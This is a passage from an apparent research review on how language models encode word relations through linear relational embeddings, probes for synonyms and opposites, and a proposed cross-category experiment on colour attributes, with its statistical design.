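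The averages were calculated from those same words. On words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, which were not used in the averages, the success rates fell to 9% for past tenses, 30% for plurals and 0% for derived words. This second test is also harder because the model has to produce several tokens.

The two results are compatible, since Reif and colleagues added a vector within a single layer, while Xia and Kalita started from a middle layer and read the answer from the last one. A model may encode the same word quite differently in those two layers, and converting one encoding into the other probably requires a matrix, even if getting from "walk" to "walked" only requires adding a vector.

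### Close pairs with and without a common difference

A fixed map works only if the two words in each pair of a relation differ in a way that is consistent across pairs. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured this consistency in word2vec, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. For each pair in BATS, they subtracted the first word's vector from the second's, then used cosine similarity to measure how parallel these differences are within each relation. They repeated the calculation after shuffling the second words so that, for instance, France was paired with Beijing.

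Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true differences are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes the differences no more parallel than a shuffled one.

| Relations in BATS | Similarity of true differences | Similarity after shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
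| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The encyclopedic relations show why shuffling is necessary. The vector differences between their paired words are more parallel than those for derived words, but they stay almost as parallel when shuffling pairs each country with the wrong capital. Countries lie in one region and capitals in another, so the difference between any country and any capital points in roughly the same direction. For synonyms and other lexical relations, the differences are hardly parallel.

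"Walk" and "walked" are close, as are "cup" and "mug". But "walk" differs from "walked" in much the same way as "jump" differs from "jumped", whereas the difference between "cup" and "mug" is unrelated to the difference between "buy" and "purchase". A map estimated from other synonyms therefore cannot produce "mug" from "cup". It could return something close to its input, but that would be "cup" again.

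Fournier and colleagues note, however, that relations with closer pairs also tended to have higher pairing consistency. This is to be expected, because two words that differ in only one respect are alike in all others. But closeness doesn't guarantee consistency, since two close words can still differ in a way that no other pair does.

Opposites are a more interesting case. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, point out that no single added vector can represent them. If adding $t$ turns "possible" into "impossible", adding $t$ again should turn "impossible" back into "possible", which requires $t$ to be zero. A matrix doesn't have this problem. Suppose that the first number of a vector encodes temperature, the second encodes size, and the third is the same for all adjectives:

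$$\text{hot} = (1, 0, 3), \quad \text{cold} = (-1, 0, 3), \quad \text{big} = (0, 1, 3), \quad \text{small} = (0, -1, 3)$$

The matrix that flips the sign of the first two numbers turns each word into its opposite, in both directions. "Hot" and "cold" are close here, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The same linear map works for every pair, even though the difference between the two vectors is not fixed. So if a study finds that opposites fail a test based on adding vectors, an LRE may still work for them.

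Words can be similar in spelling, like "boat" and "coat", in meaning, like "cup" and "mug", or in both, like "walk" and "walked". Feucht and colleagues separated similarity of spelling from similarity of meaning in Llama 2 7B using attention heads that copy either the meaning of earlier words or their exact tokens. They combined the weights of 80 such heads into a matrix that extracts what the heads read from a hidden state. With the meaning heads, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right city 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unprocessed hidden states. The token heads did better on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both sets of heads worked for plural nouns, but only the token heads worked for the "-s" forms of verbs, perhaps because these forms mark agreement more than meaning. The regularity of word forms is therefore partly a regularity of spelling,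 which synonyms lack.

### A perfect score that random pairs could also get

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, report an even sharper contrast between word forms and other relations. They extended BATS to 100 entries per relation and took word vectors from GloVe, another static system, and from the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They call a relation linear if some matrix $M$ gives zero for every related pair and for no unrelated pair:

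$$M \begin{pmatrix} e_1 \\ e_2 \end{pmatrix} = 0$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the vectors of the two words, stacked vertically. Few relations meet this condition exactly, so the matrix is chosen to make the output for related pairs as short as possible while keeping its length at least 1 for every unrelated pair. The error is the average squared length for related pairs.

| Relations | Related pairs (average) | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
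|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 177 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexical | 965 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The error for inflection was also zero in all three models. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that relations between word forms have near-perfect linear encodings, and that relations with several answers per word are harder to encode linearly.

But they calculated the error on the same pairs they used to find the matrix, which guarantees success for a one-to-one relation. GloVe vectors have 300 numbers, so a list of 100 pairs leaves many directions that no related pair uses. A matrix that responds only to those directions gives zero for every listed pair and, in practice, a nonzero value for every mismatched pair. This works just as well with randomly paired words, so the zeros don't show that "walk" and "walked" differ in a consistent way.

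The high errors are also partly built in. Suppose that bananas can be yellow or green and that lemons are only yellow. Then, for any vectors whatsoever,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{lemon} \\ \text{green} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \text{lemon} \\ \text{yellow} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \text{banana} \\ \text{green} \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} \text{banana} \\ \text{yellow} \end{pmatrix}$$

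If $M$ gives zero for the three related pairs on the right, it must also give zero for the unrelated pair on the left, which is not allowed by definition. The best compromise gives each of the three related pairs an error of 1/9. This error occurs whenever one subject has several answers and shares only some of them with another subject, regardless of how a model represents fruit.

The lexical relations have roughly ten related pairs per entry, so they contain many such overlaps. Among these relations, wholes and parts had errors between 1.11 and 1.30, while binary opposites, which share fewer answers, had errors of about 0.33. Shuffling the pairs, as Fournier and colleagues did, or testing on new ones would show how much of the contrast comes from the models. Until someone does that, Xia and Kalita, who tested on new pairs, provide much better evidence that word forms are linear.

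### Several right answers

An LRE doesn't have the same built-in problem, because it produces a vector that can give high scores to several tokens at once. For the colour of bananas, it can rank both "yellow" and "green" near the top.

Faithfulness can count a map as failing on synonyms even when it has found the right group of words. Good synonyms of "happy", such as "glad" and "joyful", may have almost the same score in the full model, so a small error in the map can change which of them comes first. "Walked" probably has no alternative with such a close score. Comparing whole sets of probabilities, as Valer and colleagues did for tense, would distinguish a map that confuses good synonyms from one that finds none.

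Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how models list several answers to one request, such as naming the cities of a country. The model first raises the scores of all the answers, then suppresses those it has already given. An LRE is a fixed map from the subject, so it can at best describe the first step, because the second also depends on the earlier answers.

### Recognising synonyms and opposites

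If results for synonyms were poor only because each word has several, the problem should disappear when researchers supply both words and ask how they are related. Two studies have done this, both with Llama 3.1 8B.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took nouns from texts in which annotators had marked each word's sense. They looked up the relations between these senses in WordNet and trained a bilinear probe to distinguish six relations from each other and from unrelated pairs. The probe scores a pair with one matrix per relation, like the rule Kim and colleagues used for family relations. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences, and no word in the test set appeared in training. They also removed pairs such as "bird" and "birds", so different forms of the same word couldn't count as synonyms. They trained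 a second probe on random vectors and subtracted its score to account for what the probe could achieve without information from the model.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) instead put both words into one prompt, such as "Consider A and B together". They averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt and trained a linear probe to classify each pair as one of four relations or "unrelated", with 1,000 pairs of each kind. The table shows both sets of results for Llama 3.1 8B. Hypernymy is the relation from a word to a more general one (dog, animal), and hyponymy is the reverse.

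| Relation | Separate sentences: F1 above random control | Same prompt: accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Antonymy (opposites) | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated | 0.46 | 0.93 |

The two columns use different measures, so only the rankings within them can be compared. Synonymy comes last in both. In the other models that Cao and colleagues tested, it scored between 0.08 and 0.12. Swapping two synonyms shouldn't change the probe's answer, but in the language models, the share of synonym pairs that the probe got right in both orders was at most 0.02 above the control. Since the probes didn't have to produce a synonym, the number of possible answers can't fully explain why synonymy is hard.

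Opposites are near the bottom of one column and at the top of the other. When "hot" and "cold" are in the same prompt, the model can compare them as it reads the second word, and the probe can detect the result. When they come from separate sentences, the probe has to find the contrast in two vectors that the model computed independently. This is probably the main reason for the gap, but there are others. Cao and colleagues had only 137 pairs of opposite senses, all nouns, while Diera and Scherp also included verbs and adjectives.

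Diera and Scherp also found that cosine similarity hardly separates synonyms from opposites in GPT-2 and Llama, although their probe can distinguish them. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features in Llama that the probe relies on. Removing the antonymy features changed the probe's classification of 62% of opposites, while removing the synonymy features changed its classification of 24% of synonyms. The signal for synonymy seems to be more spread out across features. But these experiments changed only the probe's classifications, so they don't show that the model uses the same features to name an opposite.

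Neither study estimated an LRE. A linear probe that recognises opposites with 98% accuracy shows that the model represents the relation between two given words, but an LRE would have to produce "cold" from "hot". Conversely, a relation that looks weak in Cao and colleagues' main tests could still have a good LRE from a middle layer, because those tests read only the final layer, where hidden states partly serve to predict the next word.

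### Similarity within a single relation

How close two words are also depends on which vectors one compares. In an experiment described by Cao and colleagues, Garcia (2021) gave BERT the sentence "we're going to the airport by coach" and versions with "bus" and "bicycle". "Coach" should be closer to "bus" than to "bicycle", but across such examples the synonym was closer in fewer than half of the cases with BERT, compared with more than half with static vectors. The shared context apparently made the vectors for all the words in that position similar. Closeness in GloVe or word2vec may therefore be a poor guide to closeness in the hidden states from which an LRE starts.

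All of these studies compare different relations, such as plurals with synonyms, and none shows how the map for one relation changes as its pairs become more or less similar. Plurals and synonyms also differ in spelling, in the number of right answers and in whether the relation works in both directions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of similarity. Isolating it would require comparing pairs within a single relation, for instance close synonyms such as "cup" and "mug" with looser ones such as "cup" and "goblet", matched for how confidently the model answers.

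The closest result so far is about similarity between triplets that relate wholes to parts. Proietti and Lenci (2025), cited by Cao and colleagues, looked for a single direction from wholes to their parts in the input and output vectors of Llama 2 7B. Using about 1,000 pairs, they found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals. They compared static vectors, so the model's full computation may still relate a car to its wheel and a dog to its leg in the same way.

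## How to test across categories whether the map is fixed

One test is to estimate a map from subjects to their colours using fruits, then apply it to fire engines. If it works, one fixed map may be enough. If it fails, the map may change with meaning, or the model's hidden states for fire engines may encode their colour too weakly. The published experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, because they either test subjects from the same pool as those used to estimate the map or change the relation along with the subjects.

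Christ and colleagues came closest to this test when they tried maps on the subjects of other relations. Their relations with the answers "man" and "woman" split into two groups, although they had expected all of them to share a map. One group covered roles (such as occupations and university degrees) and the other covered names (such as authors, athletes and actors). Maps from one group worked within that group but not on the other. Both groups concern gender and have the same answers, so the map seems to depend on the kind of subject. But each relation also had its own prompt, and the stereotype attached to an occupation is arguably a different property from the gender of a named athlete. A cleaner test would keep the relation and the prompt constant and change only the subjects.

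### A four-by-four table

A researcher could test "has colour" across fruits, vegetables, animals and vehicles by first averaging the local maps for eight reference fruits into an LRE. They would then measure its faithfulness on other fruits and on the other three categories. Repeating this with eight reference subjects from each of the other categories gives a 16-cell table, with a row for each reference category and a column for each test category.

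The prompt has to be the same in all 16 cells. Hernandez and colleagues placed seven reference subjects and their answers before the eighth. If we did that here, the fruit LRE would describe what the model does after a list of fruits, and the vehicle LRE would describe what it does after a list of vehicles. Those are different functions, so the table could show a difference even if the model treats fruits and vehicles alike. One solution is to take the worked examples from a fifth category, such as clothes, and use the same ones in every cell.

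Finding enough subjects is hard. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) introduces a dataset of objects with a typical colour, but only 109 objects met its requirement that at least 8 of 11 annotators agree. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) has human colour judgements for 521 common objects, using the 11 basic colour terms of English. Vehicles are the weakest of our four categories, since most cars and boats have no typical colour. We could still use them, because faithfulness compares the map with the model's own answer, but that answer would probably be only slightly more likely than the next.

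The model must also give the right answers. In the tests of Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J gave the right outside colour for only about 12 fruits besides the eight in the prompt, and the right inside colour for about 10. LLaMA-13B was right for about 15 and 17, respectively. Comparing results with those of McCoy and colleagues requires GPT-J, but a newer model would probably leave more subjects to test.

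### The table that each view predicts

The percentages in the next four tables are illustrations, not results. Each table assumes that an LRE reaches about 75% faithfulness under good conditions.

With one fixed map, it makes no difference which category supplies the reference subjects, and the table is flat apart from noise:

| Reference subjects | Fruits | Vegetables | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
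| Fruits | 76 | 74 | 73 | 75 |
| Vegetables | 75 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| Animals | 73 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| Vehicles | 74 | 73 | 75 | 76 |

McCoy and colleagues report that generalisation scales with the similarity of the entities. Scores should then be highest on the diagonal, where reference and test subjects come from the same category, and decline gradually with distance in meaning. Fruits and vegetables would do fairly well with each other's maps:

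| Reference subjects | Fruits | Vegetables | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 75 | 66 | 50 | 38 |
| Vegetables | 66 | 75 | 52 | 40 |
| Animals | 50 | 52 | 75 | 48 |
| Vehicles | 38 | 40 | 48 | 75 |

The map could also depend on meaning without changing gradually. If the model has a separate fixed map for each category, the score drops at the border and it doesn't matter how far beyond the border the test subject lies:

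| Reference subjects | Fruits | Vegetables | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 75 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Vegetables | 40 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| Animals | 40 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Vehicles | 40 | 40 | 40 | 75 |

The account of Rohweder and colleagues implies differences between columns instead. Suppose that hidden states carry colour strongly for fruits and weakly for vehicles. Every map then does well on fruits and badly on vehicles, including the map estimated from vehicles:

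| Reference subjects | Fruits | Vegetables | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 75 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Vegetables | 75 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Animals | 75 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Vehicles | 75 | 65 | 50 | 35 |

The top row of this table is almost the same as the top row of the table for gradual change, so a map estimated only from fruits cannot distinguish the two explanations, no matter how many vehicles it is tested on. The bottom row distinguishes them, because a map estimated from vehicles does well on vehicles under one explanation and badly under the other.

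The experiment needs to measure how strongly each subject carries its colour, for example by the rank of the colour in the entity lens, because guesses may be wrong. Bananas may not carry yellow strongly, even though everyone knows that they are yellow. *The World of an Octopus* hypothesises that people mention an object's colour less often when it has only one typical colour, since listeners will assume it anyway.

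A real table might have a strong diagonal and also a weak column for vehicles. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* deals with the same problem, in a table of interventions on attention heads, by subtracting the average of each column. If $F_{rt}$ is the faithfulness of the map from category $r$ on category $t$, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde F_{rt} = F_{rt} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r'} F_{r't}$$

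This adjustment removes the effect of how easy or hard the test subjects are and leaves the effect of where the map came from. It turns every cell into 0 in the table where only the columns differ. The fruit column becomes +18, +9, −7 and −19 in the table for gradual change, and +26, −9, −9 and −9 in the table with a drop at the border.

### Keeping the cells comparable

Several ordinary differences between categories could produce any of these patterns, so each needs a control.

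Some colours are more common in one category than in another. If many of the reference fruits are yellow and many of the test vehicles are white, the fruit map's constant pushes its answers for vehicles towards yellow, and accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to how the model relates vehicles to colours. Every category should therefore have the same answers in the same proportions, among both the reference and the test subjects. Red, yellow and green would work, with cherries, bananas and limes as the fruits; radishes, sweetcorn and spinach as the vegetables; lobsters, canaries and frogs as the animals; and fire engines, school buses and tanks as the vehicles. Other colours are harder to match across categories, because black vegetables and brown vehicles, for example, are hard to find.

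No single set of reference subjects is good for everything. French references spoiled the contrastive entity lens for other French speakers, but for people who spoke another language, they were the best of the four sets that Rohweder and colleagues tried. The median rank of the right answer for these people was about 6 with French references and about 93 with non-French ones. An LRE keeps its constant, so the choice of references would affect it differently.

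Restricting the test to three colours makes it easier to pass, so it needs a majority-answer baseline, the score of a map that always gives the most common answer. This baseline can be high. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* leaves out the relation from landmarks to continents because 74% of its answers are "Antarctica". The LRE of Hernandez and colleagues was faithful for 56% of the landmarks they tested, so a constant answer would probably have beaten it. With three equally common colours, the baseline is 33%, and a cell at 40% is close to failure.

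The test also has to compare subjects on which the model is equally accurate. McCoy and colleagues found that LREs generalise better for facts that the model retrieves accurately, and GPT-J may retrieve the colours of fruits more accurately than those of vehicles. Testing only subjects that the model gets right helps, but the model may give the right colour a probability of 95% for one subject and 35% for another. It would be better to pair each fruit with a vegetable, an animal and a vehicle for which the gap between the model's top two colours is about the same. The subjects should also be about equally common in text, because LREs do worse on rare ones.

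Filtering can create new imbalances. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* covers only test cases in which the model prefers the right answer and a distracting fact lowers that preference by a set amount. This filter kept 92% of the cases about associations but 49% of those about attributes. If a similar filter kept most fruits but only the most famous vehicles, the two groups would no longer be comparable. Matching has to come after filtering, and the results should include how many subjects each category lost.

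It is easy to inflate faithfulness by choosing the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects used for testing, as Rohweder and colleagues did. Suppose that all 36 of their combinations have a true faithfulness of 60% and that we test each on 20 subjects. If their errors were independent, the best combination would score about 83% on average. Different settings make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, though still above zero.

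If we tune the fruit map on the fruits in the test and then apply it to vehicles, we inflate only the diagonal of the four-by-four table. The other cells then seem to show a loss, which could be mistaken for a finding. We can avoid this by choosing one layer and one $\beta$ for the whole table, using subjects from all four categories that are not in the test. We could also choose $\beta$ again for each cell, still on separate subjects. If a larger $\beta$ makes the fruit map work on vehicles, the map had the right direction of change and only the wrong size.

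Finally, a low score on vehicles means little without a ceiling, which is the best score that any LRE could reach on them. The local map at the test subject itself is no use for this, because it reproduces the model's output at that point by construction. A fair ceiling comes from an LRE estimated near the test subject, from the eight most similar vehicles with the same mix of colours. Suppose that the fruit map scores 43% on vehicles and the baseline is 33%. The share of the possible improvement that carries over is

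$$\frac{43 - 33}{\text{ceiling} - 33}$$

This is 0.67 if the ceiling is 48% and 0.22 if it is 78%. A 48% ceiling means that no linear map works well for vehicles, while a 78% ceiling means that one does, but it differs from the fruit map.

It would also help to run the whole test on a relation that should give about the same accuracy across categories, such as a noun and its plural. Plurals apply to all four categories, models know them well, and almost every noun has its own plural, so a map that gives the same output for every noun would score poorly. If the plural map from fruits also fails on vehicles, the method loses accuracy with distance in meaning in general, and a similar loss for colours isn't evidence of anything specific to colours.

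### Telling a gradual change from a step

Categories differ in both distance and kind, so the averages in the table can't fully separate a gradual change from a step at the border. Individual subjects can. For each test subject, let $p$ be the probability that the map matches the model, $d$ the distance from the reference subjects, and $k$ a number that is 0 for the same category and 1 for a different one. A logistic regression then estimates

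$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,d + c\,k$$

If the change is gradual, $b$ is negative and $c$ is near zero, whereas if there is a step, $b$ is near zero and $c$ is negative. The next table shows both cases for a map from fruits, with invented distances. The column for gradual change uses $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = 0$, and the column for a step uses $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = -1$.

| Test subject | Distance | Same category? | Gradual change | Step |
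|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | 1 | Yes | 73% | 73% |
| Courgette | 1 | No | 73% | 50% |
| Coconut | 2 | Yes | 50% | 73% |
| Fire engine | 2 | No | 50% | 50% |

The lime and the fire engine give the same result whichever variable is responsible, so only the courgette and the coconut help to tell the variables apart. An experiment with only typical fruits and typical vehicles would have almost no cases like these, and we couldn't tell from the regression which variable was responsible. The border between fruits and vegetables is therefore the most useful one in the design, and each category needs some atypical members.

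The regression should also include variables for how strongly each test subject's hidden state encodes its colour and how large a lead the model's top answer has. If Rohweder and colleagues are right, the first variable should account for most of the variation that distance and category seemed to explain.

Estimation errors could make $b$ slightly negative even for a fixed map, so the test is worth repeating with 32 reference fruits instead of 8. Hernandez and colleagues found that scores level off after about five examples for most relations, but their test subjects came from the same pool as the examples, and testing on vehicles might require more examples.

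An ordinary regression would make the results look more certain than they are, because every test subject appears in four cells and many cells share a reference set. A clustered bootstrap, which *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* uses for its transfer table, resamples whole groups of related results instead of single ones. That paper also shuffles the labels of its relation families to see what differences arise by chance. With four categories, there are only 24 ways to shuffle the names, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Shuffling individual subjects between categories works better because it gives far more arrangements.

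### Comparing the maps themselves

Faithfulness tests the maps only through their top answers. One can also compare the Jacobians at banana and at fire engine directly, as long as the comparison ignores differences that never matter. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers, that the rows are the scores for red and yellow, and that the Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{banana}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{engine}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 6 \\ -1 & -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

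The two matrices have very different entries. But if the second number is the same for every subject, any two subjects differ by a vector of the form $(t, 0)$, and both matrices turn it into $(t, -t)$, so they are the same map for finding colours.

A better comparison takes many pairs of real subjects, multiplies the difference between their hidden states by each Jacobian, and checks whether the resulting changes in the colour scores agree. It also takes much less computation. A full Jacobian takes one pass through the model for each number in the hidden state, or 4,096 passes in GPT-J, while the standard method that Rohweder and colleagues use gives the product of a Jacobian and one direction in a small, fixed number of passes. This matters because the comparison needs a separate result for every subject, not just an average over eight. Valer and colleagues warn that estimating Jacobians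 can add numerical noise, so it would be wise to repeat the calculation with slightly different prompts and see how much the Jacobian at a single subject varies.

It is also informative to compute the Jacobian at points between two subjects. Hernandez and colleagues point out that integrating the Jacobian along a straight line from one hidden state to another gives the exact change in the output. This calculation showed that $\beta$ was needed. For the sports that athletes play, it gave a ratio of 2.5 ± 1.0, which suggests that the Jacobian varies quite a lot between pairs of athletes. Along the line from banana to fire engine, the Jacobian would drift steadily if the map changed gradually and jump if it changed in a step. However, the points in between are not the hidden states of any real subject, and the model may behave strangely there.

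The edit test would use the fruit map to change the model's hidden state for a fire engine from red to yellow, then check whether the model answers "yellow". Replacing the whole hidden state with that of a school bus would give the upper limit. Edits tend to succeed more often than maps are faithful, so success with the fruit map would be weak evidence for a fixed map. If the fruit map's edits failed on vehicles while the vehicle map's edits worked, that would be strong evidence against a fixed map.

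The layer for edits has to be chosen separately, because in GPT-J edits stop working at an earlier layer than the one where faithfulness drops. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit changes the hidden state at only one layer, while later positions have already received information about the original subject from the layers below. When they chose layers to maximise faithfulness instead of edit success, the correlation between the two measures fell from 0.84 to 0.74. A study should therefore fix its rule for choosing layers in advance, since picking whichever rule gave the clearer table would bias the results.

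Wrong answers can also help show why a map failed. When the map for capitals failed in the study by Rohweder and colleagues, it sometimes returned the country's own name, as for Kazakhstan and Vietnam, or another well-known city, such as Geneva for Switzerland. If a fruit map gives "yellow" for a fire engine, its constant has probably outweighed a weak signal from the subject. If it gives "truck", the map is passing on information about the fire engine other than its color.

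### How many subjects the test needs

If a map has a true faithfulness of $p$ and we test it on $n$ independent subjects, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% faithfulness, $p(1-p)$ is 0.24. The standard errors in percentage points are then:

| Test subjects per cell | Standard error of one cell | Standard error of the difference between two cells |
|---|---|---|
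| 12 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| 32 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The first row is roughly the number of fruits whose outside colour GPT-J knew. With 32 subjects per cell, two separate cells must differ by about 24 points for the difference to fall outside the usual 95% range. A test of that size can detect a drop from 75% to 40%, but not the 9-point step from fruits to vegetables in the table for gradual change. Even with 400 subjects per cell, the threshold is about 7 points.

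Testing two maps on the same subjects can give a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy. Suppose the vehicle map gets 22 of 32 vehicles right and the fruit map gets 16 right, including 14 that both get right. Only the ten vehicles that exactly one map gets right affect the difference, eight for the vehicle map and two for the fruit map. The difference is 19 percentage points, with a standard error of 9 points if we use the pairing and 12 if we treat the two scores as separate samples.

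*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against applying the usual standard error formula to small tests. In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, intervals based on the normal approximation were unreliable for small samples, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals remained reliable. If a map gives the correct object for all 12 test subjects, for example, the formula produces a standard error of zero, which implies that the true score is exactly 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%.

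Repeating the test with new reference subjects doesn't make up for having few test subjects. Hernandez and colleagues used 24 random draws of reference subjects, and for capitals, faithfulness averaged 84% with a standard deviation of 9 points. Averaging over draws reduces the effect of any particular reference set. But they had only 24 countries, so the same ones were tested repeatedly, and more draws would not show how well the map works for other countries.

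Four hundred test subjects per cell would require 1,600 objects with known colours, about three times as many as *The World of an Octopus* covers. A more realistic plan is to pool several relations that apply to all four categories, such as what a thing is made of, how big it is or where it is found. Thirteen relations with 32 subjects each would give 416 results per cell. The same objects would recur in different relations, so the precision would be somewhat worse than the formula gives, but the result would no longer depend on the peculiarities of colour.

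### Choosing a measure of similarity

The distance $d$ in the regression could come from people, an older language system or the model under test, and the choice affects what a result means.

People's judgements are the best option, as long as they rate how similar two things are and not how related. Rating every pair is a lot of work, because 128 subjects make 8,128 pairs. Property norms take less work. They are lists of features that people write down for each object, such as "has wheels" or "is edible", and two objects are similar if their lists overlap. *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (2022) bases its test on norms for 541 concrete objects, with 30 participants for each object.

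Many people write "is yellow" for both bananas and lemons in the norms, so the two objects count as similar partly because they have the same colour. An LRE whose constant favours yellow would then do well on "similar" subjects simply because they are yellow too. To avoid this, the experimenter should remove colour features from the norms before calculating the overlap. Ratings of overall similarity can have the same problem, and colour is harder to remove from them, so the regression should also include whether a test subject has the same colour as most of the reference subjects.

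Static vectors such as GloVe's are available for nearly every word and don't depend on the model under test. But they are based on which words appear near each other, so the vectors for "tractor" and "cabbage" may be close because both belong on a farm. They are useful for checking the human data but can't replace it.

Distance between the model's own hidden states is the most convenient measure of similarity, but it is circular, because general curvature in the map would by itself make transfer decline with that distance. It is still worth measuring, so that the regression can include it alongside human similarity judgments. If the human judgments add no predictive power, curvature is enough to explain the decline.

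### Does the relation shape the similarity?

How similar two subjects are might depend on the relation, rather than being fixed as we have assumed so far. For example, a fire engine is like a cherry in colour but like a bus in most other ways. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether relations between distant domains affect how a model arranges its representations.

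One of their examples compares words for water with temperatures in degrees. For each concept, they averaged the hidden states from texts that express it and subtracted the average for texts that don't. They then calculated the differences between concepts within each domain and called these differences moves. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They measured how similar the moves within each domain are to one another, then checked whether the two domains have the same pattern of similarities.

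In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the patterns had a rank correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures gave an average correlation of 0.31, and only 5% of the random arrangements exceeded 0.41. The average is above zero because two moves that start or end at the same concept are similar regardless of the pairing. Cowley and colleagues also found matching patterns for three metaphors, such as argument and war, although the result for ideas and food was fragile. Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched reliably. The clear results also held in two models with 32 billion parameters.

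The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, so the comparison didn't come from the prompts. The model's standing representations already reflect a relation between the two domains. But matching moves in the two domains pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. If colours behave like this, the model could arrange red, yellow and green the same way for fruits and vehicles, but along different directions of the hidden state. A map that had learned only the fruit directions would then fail on vehicles, and the table would show a drop at the category border even though the model organises the colours in both categories the same way. An LRE might still work on both, because one matrix can respond to many directions at once. Cowley and colleagues showed an arrangement but didn't test whether the model uses it.

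They also didn't vary the question, so they don't show whether asking about colour makes a fire engine more similar to a cherry. The question comes after the subject in the prompt, so it can't change the subject's hidden state, but worked examples placed before the subject can. The four-by-four test could measure this effect by computing the distances between subjects twice, once after examples about colour and once after examples about another property, such as weight. If the order of the distances changes, similarity depends on the relation, and the regression should use the distances from the colour prompt alongside human ratings.

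A regression on ranks is safer than one on raw cosines, because Cowley and colleagues cite evidence that cosine distance follows distance in meaning only between nearby concepts. For concepts further apart, such as bananas and fire engines, cosine distance still gives the right order but not the right size.

### Training on herbivores and testing on carnivores

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) provides a small precedent for testing a single relation across categories. Bogdan gave Llama 3.2 3B short texts that pair a food with an animal, such as "A leaf and a deer", and trained a classifier to predict from the hidden states whether the animal would eat the food. He trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse.

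A simple classifier should fail at this. Among herbivores, the answer is yes for every plant and no for every meat, so the easiest rule to learn is "plants get a yes", which is wrong for every carnivore. Bogdan dealt with this by standardising the hidden states separately for each food. A made-up example with a single number shows how this can work. A plant adds 3 and a meat subtracts 3, and the number rises by 0.5 if the animal would eat the food and falls by 0.5 if it wouldn't.

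| Text | Would eat? | Number | After subtracting the food's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, deer | Yes | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Steak, deer | No | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Leaf, wolf | No | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Steak, wolf | Yes | −2.5 | 0.5 |

The original numbers teach the classifier that positive means yes, and it then gets both wolves wrong. After the subtraction, the same rule is right for both. The part that remains is an interaction, because the effect of the leaf depends on which animal comes with it. If the hidden state were just the sum of an animal part and a food part, nothing useful would remain, and the classifier would be guessing. (This assumes that each food's average covers both kinds of animal.)

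The classifier did best at layer 10 of 28. In the same model, features of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between four objects in layers 10 to 15. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy on the food task was higher, and relations between two objects peaked twice, around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. This is a reason to report the colour test's table at several layers, since a single layer chosen from a small model could fall between the peaks of a large one.

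The experiment is a limited test of whether the map is fixed. It has only two categories, so it can't distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. It also has no score for training on some herbivores and testing on others, which is needed to measure how much accuracy falls when the category changes. And both the food and the animal appear in the text, so the classifier only has to recognise a match, whereas an LRE has to produce the answer.

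A probe can learn to solve the task itself and so overstate what the network represents, as Hernandez and colleagues note. Training on one category and testing on another makes this less likely, because a rule that fits only herbivores won't work on carnivores. To show that the model uses the information, we would still need to edit that information and check that the model then treats the wolf as an animal that eats leaves.

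## How meanings interact when people combine concepts
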